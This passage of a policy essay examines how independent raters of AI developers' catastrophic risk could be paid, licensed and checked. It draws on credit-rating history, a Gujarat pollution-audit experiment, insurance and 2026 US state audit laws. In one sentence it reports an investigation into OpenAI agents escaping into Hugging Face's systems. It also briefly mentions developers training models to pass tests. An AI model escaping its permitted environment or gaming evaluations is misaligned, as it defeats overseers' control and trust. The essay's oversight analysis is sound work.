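Moody's gave its top grade, AAA, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Only six private-sector companies in the United States held that grade. By April 2010, 73% of the mortgage securities that Moody's had graded AAA in 2006 had been downgraded to junk, according to the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission.

The agencies earned almost three times as much from rating these products as from rating corporate bonds. The banks that sold the securities could easily take their next deal to another agency, and Gary Witt, a former managing director at Moody's, told the commission that they routinely threatened to do so.

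Besides payment, the commission blamed faulty computer models, a lack of resources and weak public oversight. A rater with no conflict of interest could have used the same bad models. But there is some evidence that commercial pressure made things worse. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites Griffin and Tang's study of a single rating agency. The agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side, and the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades.

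A rater of AI developers could be even more exposed to this pressure because it would have so few clients. If six developers paid it equal fees, losing one would cost it a sixth of its income. It would also have less reason to worry about its reputation, since a generous grade for catastrophic risk might go unchallenged for decades.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that a different payment system can fix this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, a court order has required highly polluting plants there to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollution and report to the state regulator.

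The scheme's rules were sensible. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But plants paid about $480 on average for an audit that would typically cost around $800 to do properly. At that price, many auditors probably skipped some of the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. They randomly put about half the plants in the new system and left the rest in the old one. The new system had four parts:

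- **Random assignment.** Each plant had to use the auditor it was given.
- **Pooled payment.** Auditors received a flat fee of about $900 from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- **Back-checks.** Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings were closest to the back-checks earned $1,050 per audit. The next quarter earned $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

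Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had the colleges check some plants in the old system, whose auditors didn't expect it. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for particles in the air, but the back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. Auditors had reported 73% of readings just below the limit, compared with 19% in the back-checks. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

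The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Better auditors don't seem to explain this, because some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants in the new one. Some false reporting continued, though. Auditors in the new system reported 39% of particle readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than plants in the comparison group. Water pollution accounted for most of the difference, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group also made the difference larger. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the difference fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

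The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts. The regulator rarely imposed its harshest penalties on plants slightly over the limit, but used them in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded it tenfold. More honest reports therefore changed behavior mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them. An honest safety rating might do much less if no charge depended on it.

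The experiment tested the four parts as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Some evidence suggests that pay for accuracy helped. Reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations in the new system when the bonuses began, and there was no similar rise in the old system. But other things could have changed at the same time, and the researchers doubt that some parts would work alone. For instance, an auditor who received a higher fee without checks could keep the extra money and continue to invent readings.

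Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. Gujarat adopted random assignment statewide in 2015. Software now picks the auditor and plants pay a fixed fee, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research center behind the experiment. 3ie, a nonprofit that supported the evaluation, says it helped that industry, auditors and the regulator all agreed the old system wasn't working.

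AI safety is harder to back-check than pollution. Two teams measuring emissions from the same chimney can expect similar results, but they can't measure the chance of a catastrophe. They can repeat a specific test, such as whether a model helps with a cyberattack after an expert has spent a week trying to bypass its safeguards. Back-checks could therefore keep raters honest about the evidence, but estimating a probability from it would still require judgment.

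### How AI evaluators are paid in late 2026

AI developers still control most outside testing of their models. They either invite evaluators or commission and pay them, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). The developers largely decide what the evaluators test, how much time they get and what the public sees. Most of the paper's authors work for organizations that evaluate AI or promote its evaluation, so they have a stake in the subject. But developers' own descriptions of outside testing mostly match this account.

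In September 2026, under public and political pressure, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedding independent evaluators inside their companies. The evaluators would have "employee-like" privileges and could examine models before release. Anthropic then worked with the consulting firm Accenture to create a full evaluation practice.

This could solve a serious problem, since outside testers often get too little access to a model and too little time with it. But it doesn't make them independent, because an evaluator whose access depends on the developer's goodwill may hesitate to publish embarrassing findings. Kalkar and colleagues report that disputes over publishing findings have already begun, and that limits on time and information raise doubts about the quality of the work. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, also notes questions about the evaluators'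 independence and the state of the science.

Control over publication can have the same effect as rating shopping. A developer that can block reports can publish only its best result, as Meta could after its 27 private leaderboard tests, so it doesn't need three raters to choose from. An embedding agreement should therefore give the evaluator the right to publish its conclusions on a fixed schedule, and let the developer correct errors and remove details that would help attackers.

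Some evaluators avoid developers' money. METR, which investigated the escape of OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face's systems, says it takes no funding from frontier labs. But *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics object to its other ties to the labs. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR says he joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee had also recently moved to METR.

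These ties don't show that the investigation was biased. The field is small, and people who have built frontier models are often the best qualified to test them. Still, changing who pays would leave these conflicts in place. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. This would reduce the appearance of bias but would shrink an already small pool of experts.

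### Other ways to pay

The alternatives differ in who chooses the rater as well as who pays:

| Who pays | Who chooses the rater | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The rated developer | The developer | Shopping and fear of losing the client |
| All developers, through a levy | A public body or random draw | Few qualified raters have no ties to developers |
| Developers that join a clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Developers that expect bad grades may stay out |
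| Users of the rating | The users | Users may want a particular grade, and potential victims don't buy ratings |
| An insurer | The insurer | It loses nothing on harm its policy doesn't cover |
| The government, which withholds pay for missed problems | The developer, from a licensed list | The government has to discover what the rater missed |

A levy with random assignment is closest to the system that worked in Gujarat, and it would be cheap. At the staffing rates in the Google DeepMind review, examining the main releases of 12 developers would cost about $14 million a year. Back-checking a fifth of the work would raise the total to about $17 million, or $1.4 million per developer.

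The law would have to make the levy compulsory and independent of the grades. Assigning a new rater every year could waste a lot of time, because each one would have to learn how the developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in complex fields such as financial auditing. A three-year assignment might be a reasonable compromise for AI, as long as neither side could end it early over a bad grade.

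The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes something similar for the United States. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from AI companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. The proposal has private auditors do the work under government oversight, partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies.

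The opt-in is a weak point because a developer that expects a bad grade has the most to lose from giving up its choice of auditor, so it is the least likely to join. A government could fix this by charging developers outside the clearinghouse as if they had the worst grade. As a federal body, the clearinghouse could also come under political pressure, though a public random draw would make it harder for officials to send a friendly auditor to a favored company.

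### Ratings paid for by users

Having investors buy the ratings, as they did under S&P's old system, may not remove the conflict of interest. Investors want accurate ratings, but an investor that already owns a bond would also like its rating to stay high. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes research suggesting that clients' positions can bias the ratings they pay for, although the bias is smaller when the rated company has more sophisticated investors to scrutinize the ratings.

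Business customers could have the same conflict. A bank that has built its customer service on one developer's model would not welcome a grade that forced it to switch. Charging users also works badly for a public grade, because anyone can read it without paying. If the rater keeps the grade private to protect its sales, the people who might be harmed can't see it. They have little reason to buy ratings individually, since each faces small risks from many developers and can do little about any of them.

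### Whether insurers' money makes them honest

LawAI argues that AI developers shouldn't choose and pay their own certifiers, and that mandatory liability insurance would work better because insurers lose their own money when they misjudge a risk. This argument is good when the insurer has to cover the whole loss, but it fails when the loss is far above the policy limit.

Suppose an insurer thinks the developer in the example has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing the $1 trillion accident, when the true chance is 0.2%. The cost of this mistake to the insurer depends on the policy:

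| What the policy pays after the accident | Expected yearly payout at 0.1% | Expected yearly payout at 0.2% | Cost of the mistake to the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All $1 trillion | $1 billion | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| Up to $2 billion | $2 million | $4 million | $2 million |
| Up to $300 million | $300,000 | $600,000 | $300,000 |
| Nothing, because of an exclusion | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The mistake hides $1 billion a year of expected harm. With a $300 million limit, the insurer bears 0.03% of that, so protecting its own capital justifies spending at most $300,000 a year on correcting the mistake. If it has passed 90% of the risk to a reinsurer, that maximum falls to $30,000.

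The same insurer would have good reason to study the risk of a $100 million data theft, because it would pay the whole loss. Its work might also reduce catastrophic risk where the same safeguards prevent both thefts and catastrophes, such as security that stops thieves from copying customer records or the model. But the insurer would gain almost nothing from checking a safeguard that matters only for the largest disasters.

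Developers can shop for insurers too. If three insurers make honest but imperfect estimates, the one that underestimates the risk most will probably offer the lowest premium and get the contract. When losses are common, the insurer soon learns from claims that it should charge more. But an accident with a 0.2% yearly chance happens about once in 500 years on average, so the insurer could keep undercharging the developer for a very long time.

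A law could require higher coverage limits and ban exclusions for catastrophes, but insurers would still have to be able to pay the claims. An insurer with $10 billion can lose no more than $10 billion, even if it has promised to cover a $1 trillion loss. For the largest risks, having insurers use grades from an independently funded rater would make more sense than relying on the insurers' own potential losses to keep them careful.

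### Paying raters to catch unsafe developers

Another option is to pay raters a bounty for each unsafe developer they catch. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) tested this in a mathematical model of regulatory markets, Gillian Hadfield's system of licensed private regulators, and found that the bounties would fail.

In the model, a regulator can invest in good tests, which cost it 1 unit and catch an unsafe company 60% of the time, or do nothing and catch nobody. Companies can see which it has chosen. The important case is when they behave safely under a good regulator and take risks under a bad one. With a government payment of 1.2 units, the regulator's profits are:

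| Payment rule | Good regulator | Bad regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty for each unsafe company caught | −1 | 0 |
| Regular payment, withdrawn if it misses an unsafe company | 0.2 | 0 |

Under the bounty, a good regulator deters companies from taking risks and then has no unsafe companies to catch. It loses money and stops investing, and the companies go back to taking risks. Regular pay rewards the regulator for deterring them, but the government takes the payment back if the regulator misses unsafe companies, so a bad regulator gets nothing. Bova and colleagues call this arrangement a vigilant incentive.

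It fails when companies take risks whatever the regulator does, because a good regulator will still miss some of them and lose money under either rule. A much larger payment would keep it in business, but it would also encourage heavy regulation where the risks are low and caution isn't worth the delay. The model also depends on companies being able to see how good their regulator is.

The bigger difficulty is that the government has to find out what the regulator missed. Suppose it discovers a miss with probability d. A bad regulator then keeps its payment g with probability 1 − d, so good testing pays only if

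d × g > 1

where 1 is the cost of good testing. If the government discovers one miss in ten, the payment has to be more than ten times that cost. For catastrophic risks, waiting for an accident to reveal the miss would make d close to zero.

Back-checks can raise the chance of catching a careless rater even if no accident happens. Suppose a rater reviews four unsafe models a year without real testing, and a second team rechecks a random fifth of all reviews. The chance that at least one of the four is rechecked is 59%. If a recheck always exposes the problem and the rater then loses its pay for the year, paying the rater about 1.7 times the cost of good testing is enough to make testing worthwhile. But the second team can expose only problems it knows how to find, so neither team would lose money over a danger that both had missed.

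## Who licenses the raters

Someone needs authority over raters to check their work and withhold their pay. The US government has given some bond raters official status since 1975, but it barely supervised them for three decades, so that history is mostly an example of what to avoid.

### Bond ratings in US law

In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began using bond ratings to decide how much capital brokerage firms need. Its rule marks down the value of a firm's investments in case the firm has to sell them quickly, and it marked down well-rated bonds by less. Only ratings from a "nationally recognized statistical rating organization" counted. By the 2000s, the markdown on a bond with five to ten years left was 7% if two recognized agencies rated it investment grade, and generally 15% if they didn't. On $1 billion of bonds, the better rating freed $80 million of capital.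 Regulators of banks, insurers and money-market funds wrote similar rules.

These rules made a good rating worth having even if nobody believed it. A brokerage firm might think a rater was careless, but the rater's investment grade would still free the $80 million. The law professor Frank Partnoy calls this a regulatory license, because the agency is selling favorable legal treatment along with its opinion. Official recognition doesn't make ratings worthless, since ratings of ordinary companies continued to predict default fairly well. But demand for mortgage ratings stayed strong while their quality collapsed.

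The SEC recognized Moody's, S&P and Fitch at the start and never formally defined what an agency had to do to join them. In practice, a newcomer had to show that big investors already relied on its ratings, which was hard without recognition. The SEC admitted four more agencies by the early 1990s, but mergers left only the original three by the end of 2000. A 2006 law created a formal application process, and about ten agencies are now registered, including KBRA, which rated Anthropic. The original three still account for roughly 95% of outstanding ratings, which suggests the old barrier wasn't the main cause of the concentration. Investors know the big names, and a company gains little from a rating by an agency its lenders don't know.

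The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required federal agencies to stop relying on credit ratings in their rules. The SEC removed them from the brokerage rule in 2013, and firms now judge for themselves which bonds are safe. The act also required the SEC to inspect every registered rating agency once a year, and let it revoke a rating agency's registration for one class of securities. It kept a 2006 ban on regulating rating methods, so an inspector can check whether a rating agency followed its own method but can't demand a better one.

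Congress also tried to make the agencies liable for ratings printed in bond sale documents, but the agencies refused permission to print them. SEC rules required ratings in the documents for many bonds backed by loans, so the market for those bonds stalled within days. The SEC's staff then waived the requirement, and the agencies escaped the new liability.

A charge based on AI safety grades would create artificial demand for ratings, as the 1975 brokerage rule did. Developers would want a good grade for the discount, whether or not anyone trusted the rater. Congress could remove ratings from the brokerage rule because firms can assess bonds themselves, but a charge that varies with risk requires someone to estimate that risk. The government would therefore have to supervise the raters from the start.

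### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a system in which a rater's license depends on results. In their regulatory markets, the government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate. Private regulators work out how to achieve it and apply for licenses. Each developer must hire a licensed regulator but can choose which one. The government tracks the results of each regulator's clients and can revoke the regulator's license if those results are poor.

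Competition is supposed to reward private regulators that find cheaper ways to reach the required outcome, for example by replacing a month of paperwork with a better automated test. It would also reward leniency if the government didn't check whether they reached it. The government could check this for common harms such as fraud, but catastrophes are too rare, so it would need a substitute it can measure sooner, such as how often hired attackers get past a model's safeguards within a week.

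US states have mostly adopted a voluntary version. In a statement published by Fathom, which sponsored California's law, Hadfield describes a system in which government sets the outcomes, licensed experts verify them, and companies opt in for the benefits. As with the opt-in clearinghouse, a developer with dangerous systems can stay out.

### What the 2026 laws require

California, Connecticut and Illinois passed laws in 2026 on outside checks of AI. Two of the laws create independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses or designates to check AI systems or developers.

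| Law | Who approves the rater | What the rater checks | Must developers take part? | What a result changes in law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Government Operations Agency | The risks of an AI system or model | No | A completed audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody; auditors register with the same agency | Controls needed to comply with state law | Only if another law requires an audit | Nothing by itself |
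| Connecticut Public Act 26-100 | Department of Consumer Protection | Risks that the rater proposes and the state approves | No | Verification can be evidence in some private lawsuits |
| Illinois SB 315 | Nobody; the developer hires a qualified auditor | Compliance with the act, and internal controls | Yes, for large frontier developers from 2028 | The developer must publish the findings, and the state can use them |
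| FRONTIER AI Act (proposed) | US Department of Commerce | Whether the developer is reducing catastrophic risks | Yes, for very large frontier developers | Nothing yet; Congress hasn't passed it |

California's governor signed both of the state's bills on September 9, 2026. Neither law requires developers to undergo an audit, and the signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) explicitly rules out such a requirement. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) nevertheless refers to "new audit requirements".

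SB 813 gives the Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to write the criteria for IVOs. Applicants must submit their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they plan to use. The agency must also write procedures for suspending IVOs for problems such as misleading audit reports, conflicts of interest and lapses in cybersecurity.

The bill originally offered developers much more. *SB 813* (2025), the Senate Judiciary Committee's April 2025 analysis, described it as granting civil immunity for AI that a private body had certified. Another early draft, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have created a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, so a court would have assumed that the developer of a certified model had been careful unless the victim proved otherwise. The final law dropped both provisions and made the fact that an audit took place "relevant to, but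 not conclusive of," a lawsuit over harm. Victims keep their right to sue, but developers gain little by volunteering, because courts often treat compliance with industry standards that way already.

AB 1405 covers auditors who check whether a company has the internal controls it needs to comply with state law. From January 1, 2029, they must join a public registry before offering or conducting these audits. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must supply their credentials, their procedures and a description of up to 500 words. The law requires them to use competent staff, but they don't have to pass a test to register. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law only bars them from seeking or accepting one during the audit.

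Connecticut comes closer to regulatory markets. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) lets the state approve up to five IVOs for a pilot that ends in March 2031. Each applicant must name the harms it wants to prevent, define an acceptable level of risk, and propose a target and a way to measure that risk. The private applicant therefore drafts the outcome and the state only approves it, so the applicant could propose a target that its clients can easily meet.

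A developer can use Connecticut's verification as evidence only in private lawsuits over personal injury or property damage, not in cases brought by the state's attorney general. The harm must also fall within what the IVO checked. A developer that acted recklessly, misled the IVO or ignored a correction the IVO required can't use the verification at all. The law takes effect in October 2027, and the state has to evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028. Fifteen months may be enough to find out whether developers sign up, but it's far too short to find out whether verification prevents serious harm.

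Illinois is the only one of the three to require audits. The requirement covers developers of very large models with more than $500 million in annual revenue (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From January 1, 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying, a developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must be technically competent in frontier safety, but no state body tests or licenses auditors. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send the report to the state's emergency agency and attorney general.

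The auditor decides whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, which includes following its own safety framework. This fills an important gap left by scorecards that grade only written promises. But a developer can comply fully with a weak framework. If the hypothetical developer's framework doesn't call for the $300 million safety measure, the developer could pass its audit while imposing $2 billion of expected harm a year. The audits also cover only catastrophic risk, which the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* defines as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. Ordinary fraud and most data theft fall outside that definition.

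Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) warns developers that an audit report could become evidence in a lawsuit or show regulators what to investigate. That risk should make developers take the audit seriously, but it also gives them a reason to hire an auditor who writes mild reports.

### The federal bills

The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would go further than Illinois. Kalkar and colleagues report that it would require an assessment every six months by an IVO licensed through the Department of Commerce. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that already tests some models, would develop evaluation standards. The IVOs would verify that developers were reducing catastrophic risks, a more demanding test than checking whether they had followed their own frameworks.

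The Great American AI Act, a separate discussion draft from June, describes the licensing body's powers in more detail. Under the draft, CAISI would license IVOs, set their qualifications, receive their audits and suspend those that broke the rules, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Developers would have to give IVOs prompt access to staff and unredacted records. The draft would also override some state AI laws.

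The draft would protect IVOs from lawsuits except for willful misconduct. Without some protection, raters might refuse the work, as bond-rating agencies refused to let issuers print their ratings in 2010. But under the draft, a careless IVO would risk only its license and reputation. Making it liable for carelessness, up to several times its yearly fees, would give it a financial reason to be careful without bankrupting it over one missed catastrophe.

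### No grade and no price

None of the enacted state laws requires a grade that ranks developers by risk. Connecticut's IVOs decide whether a model deserves verification, and Illinois auditors report on substantial compliance and explain any deviations. California doesn't prescribe a format, so an IVO there could publish grades. A June 2026 draft of SB 813 had two levels, one for meeting the law's minimum requirements and a higher one for substantially exceeding them, but the final law has neither.

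Anthropic's own June 2026 proposal comes closest to a graded opinion. An evaluator would publish a review of the developer's risk report, stating whether it disagrees with the developer's overall assessment of each major risk. If the report gave a probability, the evaluator would in effect have to accept or reject a number. An insurer could use that judgment much more easily than a finding of compliance.

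The laws also don't set a price for risk. Illinois can fine large developers up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but it can't fine them for being risky. It can also charge them proportional shares of the cost of running the act, but a developer can't reduce its share by being safer. The legal advantages in California and Connecticut have some value. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer expects to lose $100 million a year in negligence lawsuits, and that verification would save it 10% by strengthening its defense. It would pay up to $10 million a year for verification, but it wouldn't buy the $300 million safety measure unless the IVO insisted, and then it would probably leave the program.

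European Union rules don't produce a price either. As Cooley notes, some high-risk AI systems have to pass a conformity assessment. National authorities designate private bodies to do these assessments, but the AI Act lets developers of many high-risk systems assess their own. Under the EU's 2025 code of practice, signatories commit to bringing in qualified independent evaluators for the most capable general-purpose models. Signing is voluntary, and signatories are exempt if a model is no riskier than one already assessed. They are also exempt if they searched for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one, so a shortage of evaluators weakens the requirement.

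The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to a grade. It requires very large online platforms and search engines to have yearly independent audits, which end in one of three opinions: positive, positive with comments, or negative. But these opinions measure compliance with the act, and a company doesn't pay a higher charge for a worse one.

### Testing raters and their methods

A licensing body has to find out whether raters can do the work. Kalkar and colleagues suggest proficiency tests like those forensic laboratories take. For AI, the licensing body could give applicants a model with ten planted flaws. Suppose a good rater finds each flaw 90% of the time and a poor one 50% of the time. If applicants must find at least eight, about 93% of good raters and 5% of poor ones would pass. The planted flaws would have to resemble real ones and change often, or raters would train for the test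 as developers do.

Competent raters can still use bad methods. California will ask IVO applicants for their methods, but the science of AI auditing is immature. Industry groups including the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" and lacked standards for audits and auditors. The software industry group BSA warns that official recognition could favor particular methods too early. These groups have an interest in avoiding regulation, but the concern is reasonable. A state could approve each method for only two years and renew it only with evidence that it works, such as two teams getting similar results with it or its scores predicting common kinds of misuse. An Ohio bill would similarly let the state revoke an IVO's license if its methods became obsolete.

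The Chamber also objected to the June draft's plan for a seven-member commission, arguing that seven people couldn't know enough about every industry that uses AI. The final law replaced the commission with working groups that must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers will know which tests are realistic and which ones their employers would fail, so they should advise on methods without voting on them.

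### Access and secrets

Raters need information from the developers they assess. The Illinois law entitles auditors to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but SB 813 gives IVOs no right of access, so a California IVO will see only what its contract with the developer allows.

What counts as "reasonably necessary" is open to dispute. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the rater write a plan before testing starts, listing the evidence it needs and why. A developer that objected to a request would have to offer an alternative, and a neutral arbitrator would make a binding decision. They borrow part of this from the Digital Services Act, under which platforms can propose other data when researchers ask for access. The arbitrator would need a short deadline, because a two-month dispute could easily outlast the test's usefulness.

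They also want raters to be able to report having too little evidence to reach a conclusion. AB 1405 includes a version of this by requiring auditors to describe any serious gaps in their access. A charge based on the worst case when evidence is missing would need an exception for evidence that doesn't exist yet, such as the record of a model's first week in public use.

Developers have good reasons to protect some information. A stolen copy of a model could be more dangerous than anything the audit prevents, and details of an unfixed weakness would help attackers. Kalkar and colleagues recommend security checks on raters, rooms or computer systems that limit copying, and penalties for leaks. The developer and the licensing body would receive the full report, while the public would get a shorter statement of what the rater tested, the overall result and its limits.

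Redactions need a check too. Under SB 813, an IVO that redacts its yearly report has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the original for five years. An Illinois developer publishes its own redacted audit, but the state also gets the report and can compare the two. If officials don't compare them, a developer could hide the audit's worst findings by claiming they are trade secrets.

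### Inspections, appeals and revoked licenses

The California and Connecticut laws rely mainly on paperwork and complaints to catch bad raters. IVOs file yearly reports, and California's agency may investigate a registered auditor after someone reports misconduct. Neither state requires officials to repeat a sample of the raters' work. A developer that receives an undeserved good result won't complain, though an employee might report a careless auditor, and AB 1405 protects those who do.

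US financial auditing shows how many problems routine inspection can find. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal, re-examines some of each large firm's audits. In its 2023 inspections, 46% of the audits it examined lacked enough evidence to support the auditor's opinion. The rate across all audits is probably lower, because the board chooses many of the audits it inspects because they look risky. A poorly supported opinion can also still be right. Even so, the auditors were licensed professionals working to detailed standards, and AI raters have neither their experience nor their standards.

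Developers also need a way to appeal. Kalkar and colleagues would send technical disputes to another licensed rater that had no part in the original work, an idea they adapted from British financial regulation. The developer should pay its charge while it appeals and get a refund with interest if it wins. Otherwise it would gain from appealing even a fair grade, because the appeal would delay payment. At 5% interest, delaying an $800 million charge by a year is worth $40 million, much more than the appeal would cost.

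Raters need similar protection from the licensing body. California has to explain its grounds in writing and give an auditor a chance to fix or contest the problem before removing the auditor from its registry. Connecticut's commissioner has broader discretion and can drop an IVO if a model it verified causes the kind of harm the IVO was supposed to prevent and that harm reveals a serious flaw in the IVO's program. Requiring a serious flaw is sensible because even an excellent rater will sometimes approve a model that later causes harm.

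The threat of revocation is weak if there are only a few raters. When Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after a criminal conviction over Enron, only four large firms were left to audit the biggest companies. The Supreme Court later overturned the conviction, but too late to save the firm. If Connecticut approves three IVOs and one does poor work, removing it could leave a third of the verified models without a rater. A regulator could more easily suspend a rater for one type of risk, as the SEC can for one class of bonds, since a rater that is bad at testing biological risks may still be good at testing cybersecurity.

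### A government agency or a body like FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private US body that licenses brokers, inspects brokerage firms and fines those that break its rules. Its member firms fund it, and the SEC supervises it. A firm can appeal a decision within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. A similar body for AI could license raters and re-inspect their work, with CAISI in the SEC's role.

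The main attraction is steady money and higher pay. Legislators can underfund a government program without repealing it. Connecticut's pilot has to operate "within available appropriations", and California's registration fees go into a fund that the agency can spend only with the legislature's approval. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reported that an earlier version of the registry would cost $5–10 million a year. If 50 auditors registered and their fees covered the full cost, each would pay $100,000–200,000, enough to drive away small research groups. AI developers could easily pay the same total.

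Brokerage firms want FINRA to catch cheats, because customers who lose money to one broker may stop trusting the others. AI developers have some of the same interest, since a disaster at one could bring strict rules for all of them, but they also want low charges and easy tests. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, while a body for frontier AI might have a dozen, so the three or four largest could agree on what they wanted and threaten to withhold their support. FINRA works as well as it does partly because the SEC can overrule it. A body for AI would need similar oversight, so the government would need its own experts anyway.

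A private body may also lack the legal authority to act alone. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A private AI regulator that could end a rater's business without government review would probably face the same challenge.

Government has a stronger claim to make decisions that expose everyone to harm, such as how much risk is acceptable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares frontier models to airplanes and wants a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration, with power to block releases. But the agency would be open to political pressure, and a president could use the raters' licenses to punish or reward a developer. Fixed terms for the agency's leaders and published reasons for each decision would help, although recent Supreme Court rulings have made it easier for presidents to remove such officials.

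Both kinds of body would hire from the same small group of experts. Inspecting a fifth of the work of 48 full-time reviewers would take about ten more people with similar skills, and most candidates would have worked with the developers or the raters. Kalkar and colleagues cite research by Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva on a possible "monoculture", in which evaluators and developers' staff know each other socially and think about AI risk in similar ways. Even if no one paid anyone else for a favorable judgment, they could all overlook the same danger.

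Critics can see opposite biases in this. Those who think catastrophic risk is exaggerated may see the evaluators as activists who will grade every capable model harshly. Kalkar and colleagues worry more that the focus on catastrophes suits frontier developers and diverts attention from harms in hiring, public services and other everyday uses. They want lawmakers to decide which risks need checking, so that raters can't use their licenses to promote their own priorities. Their own organizations would gain work if IVOs covered everyday uses, but it still makes sense for elected officials to decide.

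A government agency funded by a compulsory levy on developers looks like the best compromise. The levy would give it steadier funding than yearly appropriations, and developers would have no vote on raters' licenses. The agency could hire inspectors from insurance, aviation safety and computer security as well as from AI companies, and train them with the planted-flaw tests. The tests would also give it some evidence about bias. If the raters who worry most about catastrophes keep reporting dangers in models that have none, or the most skeptical raters keep missing planted flaws, the agency can judge them by those errors rather than their opinions.

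## Whether published grades change what developers do

A licensing agency could take years to set up, but anyone can publish a grade today. Because a grade carries no charge, it changes what a developer does only if it influences people the developer depends on, mainly customers, investors and staff. In the running example, the $300 million safety measure saves the developer $200 million a year in expected liability, so the publicity would have to be worth another $100 million for the developer to break even.

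If a developer has $20 billion in sales and keeps 20% of any extra revenue as profit, a better grade would only have to raise sales by 2.5% to cover a $100 million safeguard. But customers would have to pay for a safeguard that mostly protects other people.

### Customers, investors and staff

Customers mostly respond to risks they would bear themselves. A hospital that buys an AI model worries about bad medical advice and leaked patient records because it would face the lawsuits. Some customers do care about harm to strangers, or fear being linked to a scandal. An overall grade could also help strangers if customers chose a developer for its high grade without checking which risks the grade covered. But the developer could then raise its grade by fixing whatever was cheapest to fix.

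Investors care about harm to strangers when it leads to fines, lawsuits or lost sales. In the running example, the $200 million saving in liability already reflects everything they could lose, so they have no financial reason to supply the missing $100 million. A pension fund that owns shares across the whole stock market is a partial exception, since a disaster on that scale would also damage its other holdings, but it would still have to persuade the developer's other owners.

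Employees may be best placed to make a developer consider strangers' interests, because many researchers choose an employer partly on moral grounds and are hard to replace. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* describes a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". But employees also have salaries, shares and careers to protect. Fortune (2026) reported that month that Anthropic and OpenAI both seemed to be struggling to balance safety research against building models that win customers, as they prepared to go public. If the most worried employees resign, the company may face less internal pressure.

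### When clients pay for a safer model

Customer pressure on developers works best when unsafe output costs the customer money. Tsoy (2026) models this case in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, with one AI provider and several competing client firms, such as travel agencies that use the provider's AI as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveler bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency loses reputation or pays a penalty. The provider pays nothing directly, but an extension of the model that makes the provider liable gives similar results.

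The provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each client then negotiates a fee, adds safety training of its own if it wants to, and competes with the other clients for sales. A client's cost per unit of output is

c = a + b ÷ (k + n^ρ)^β

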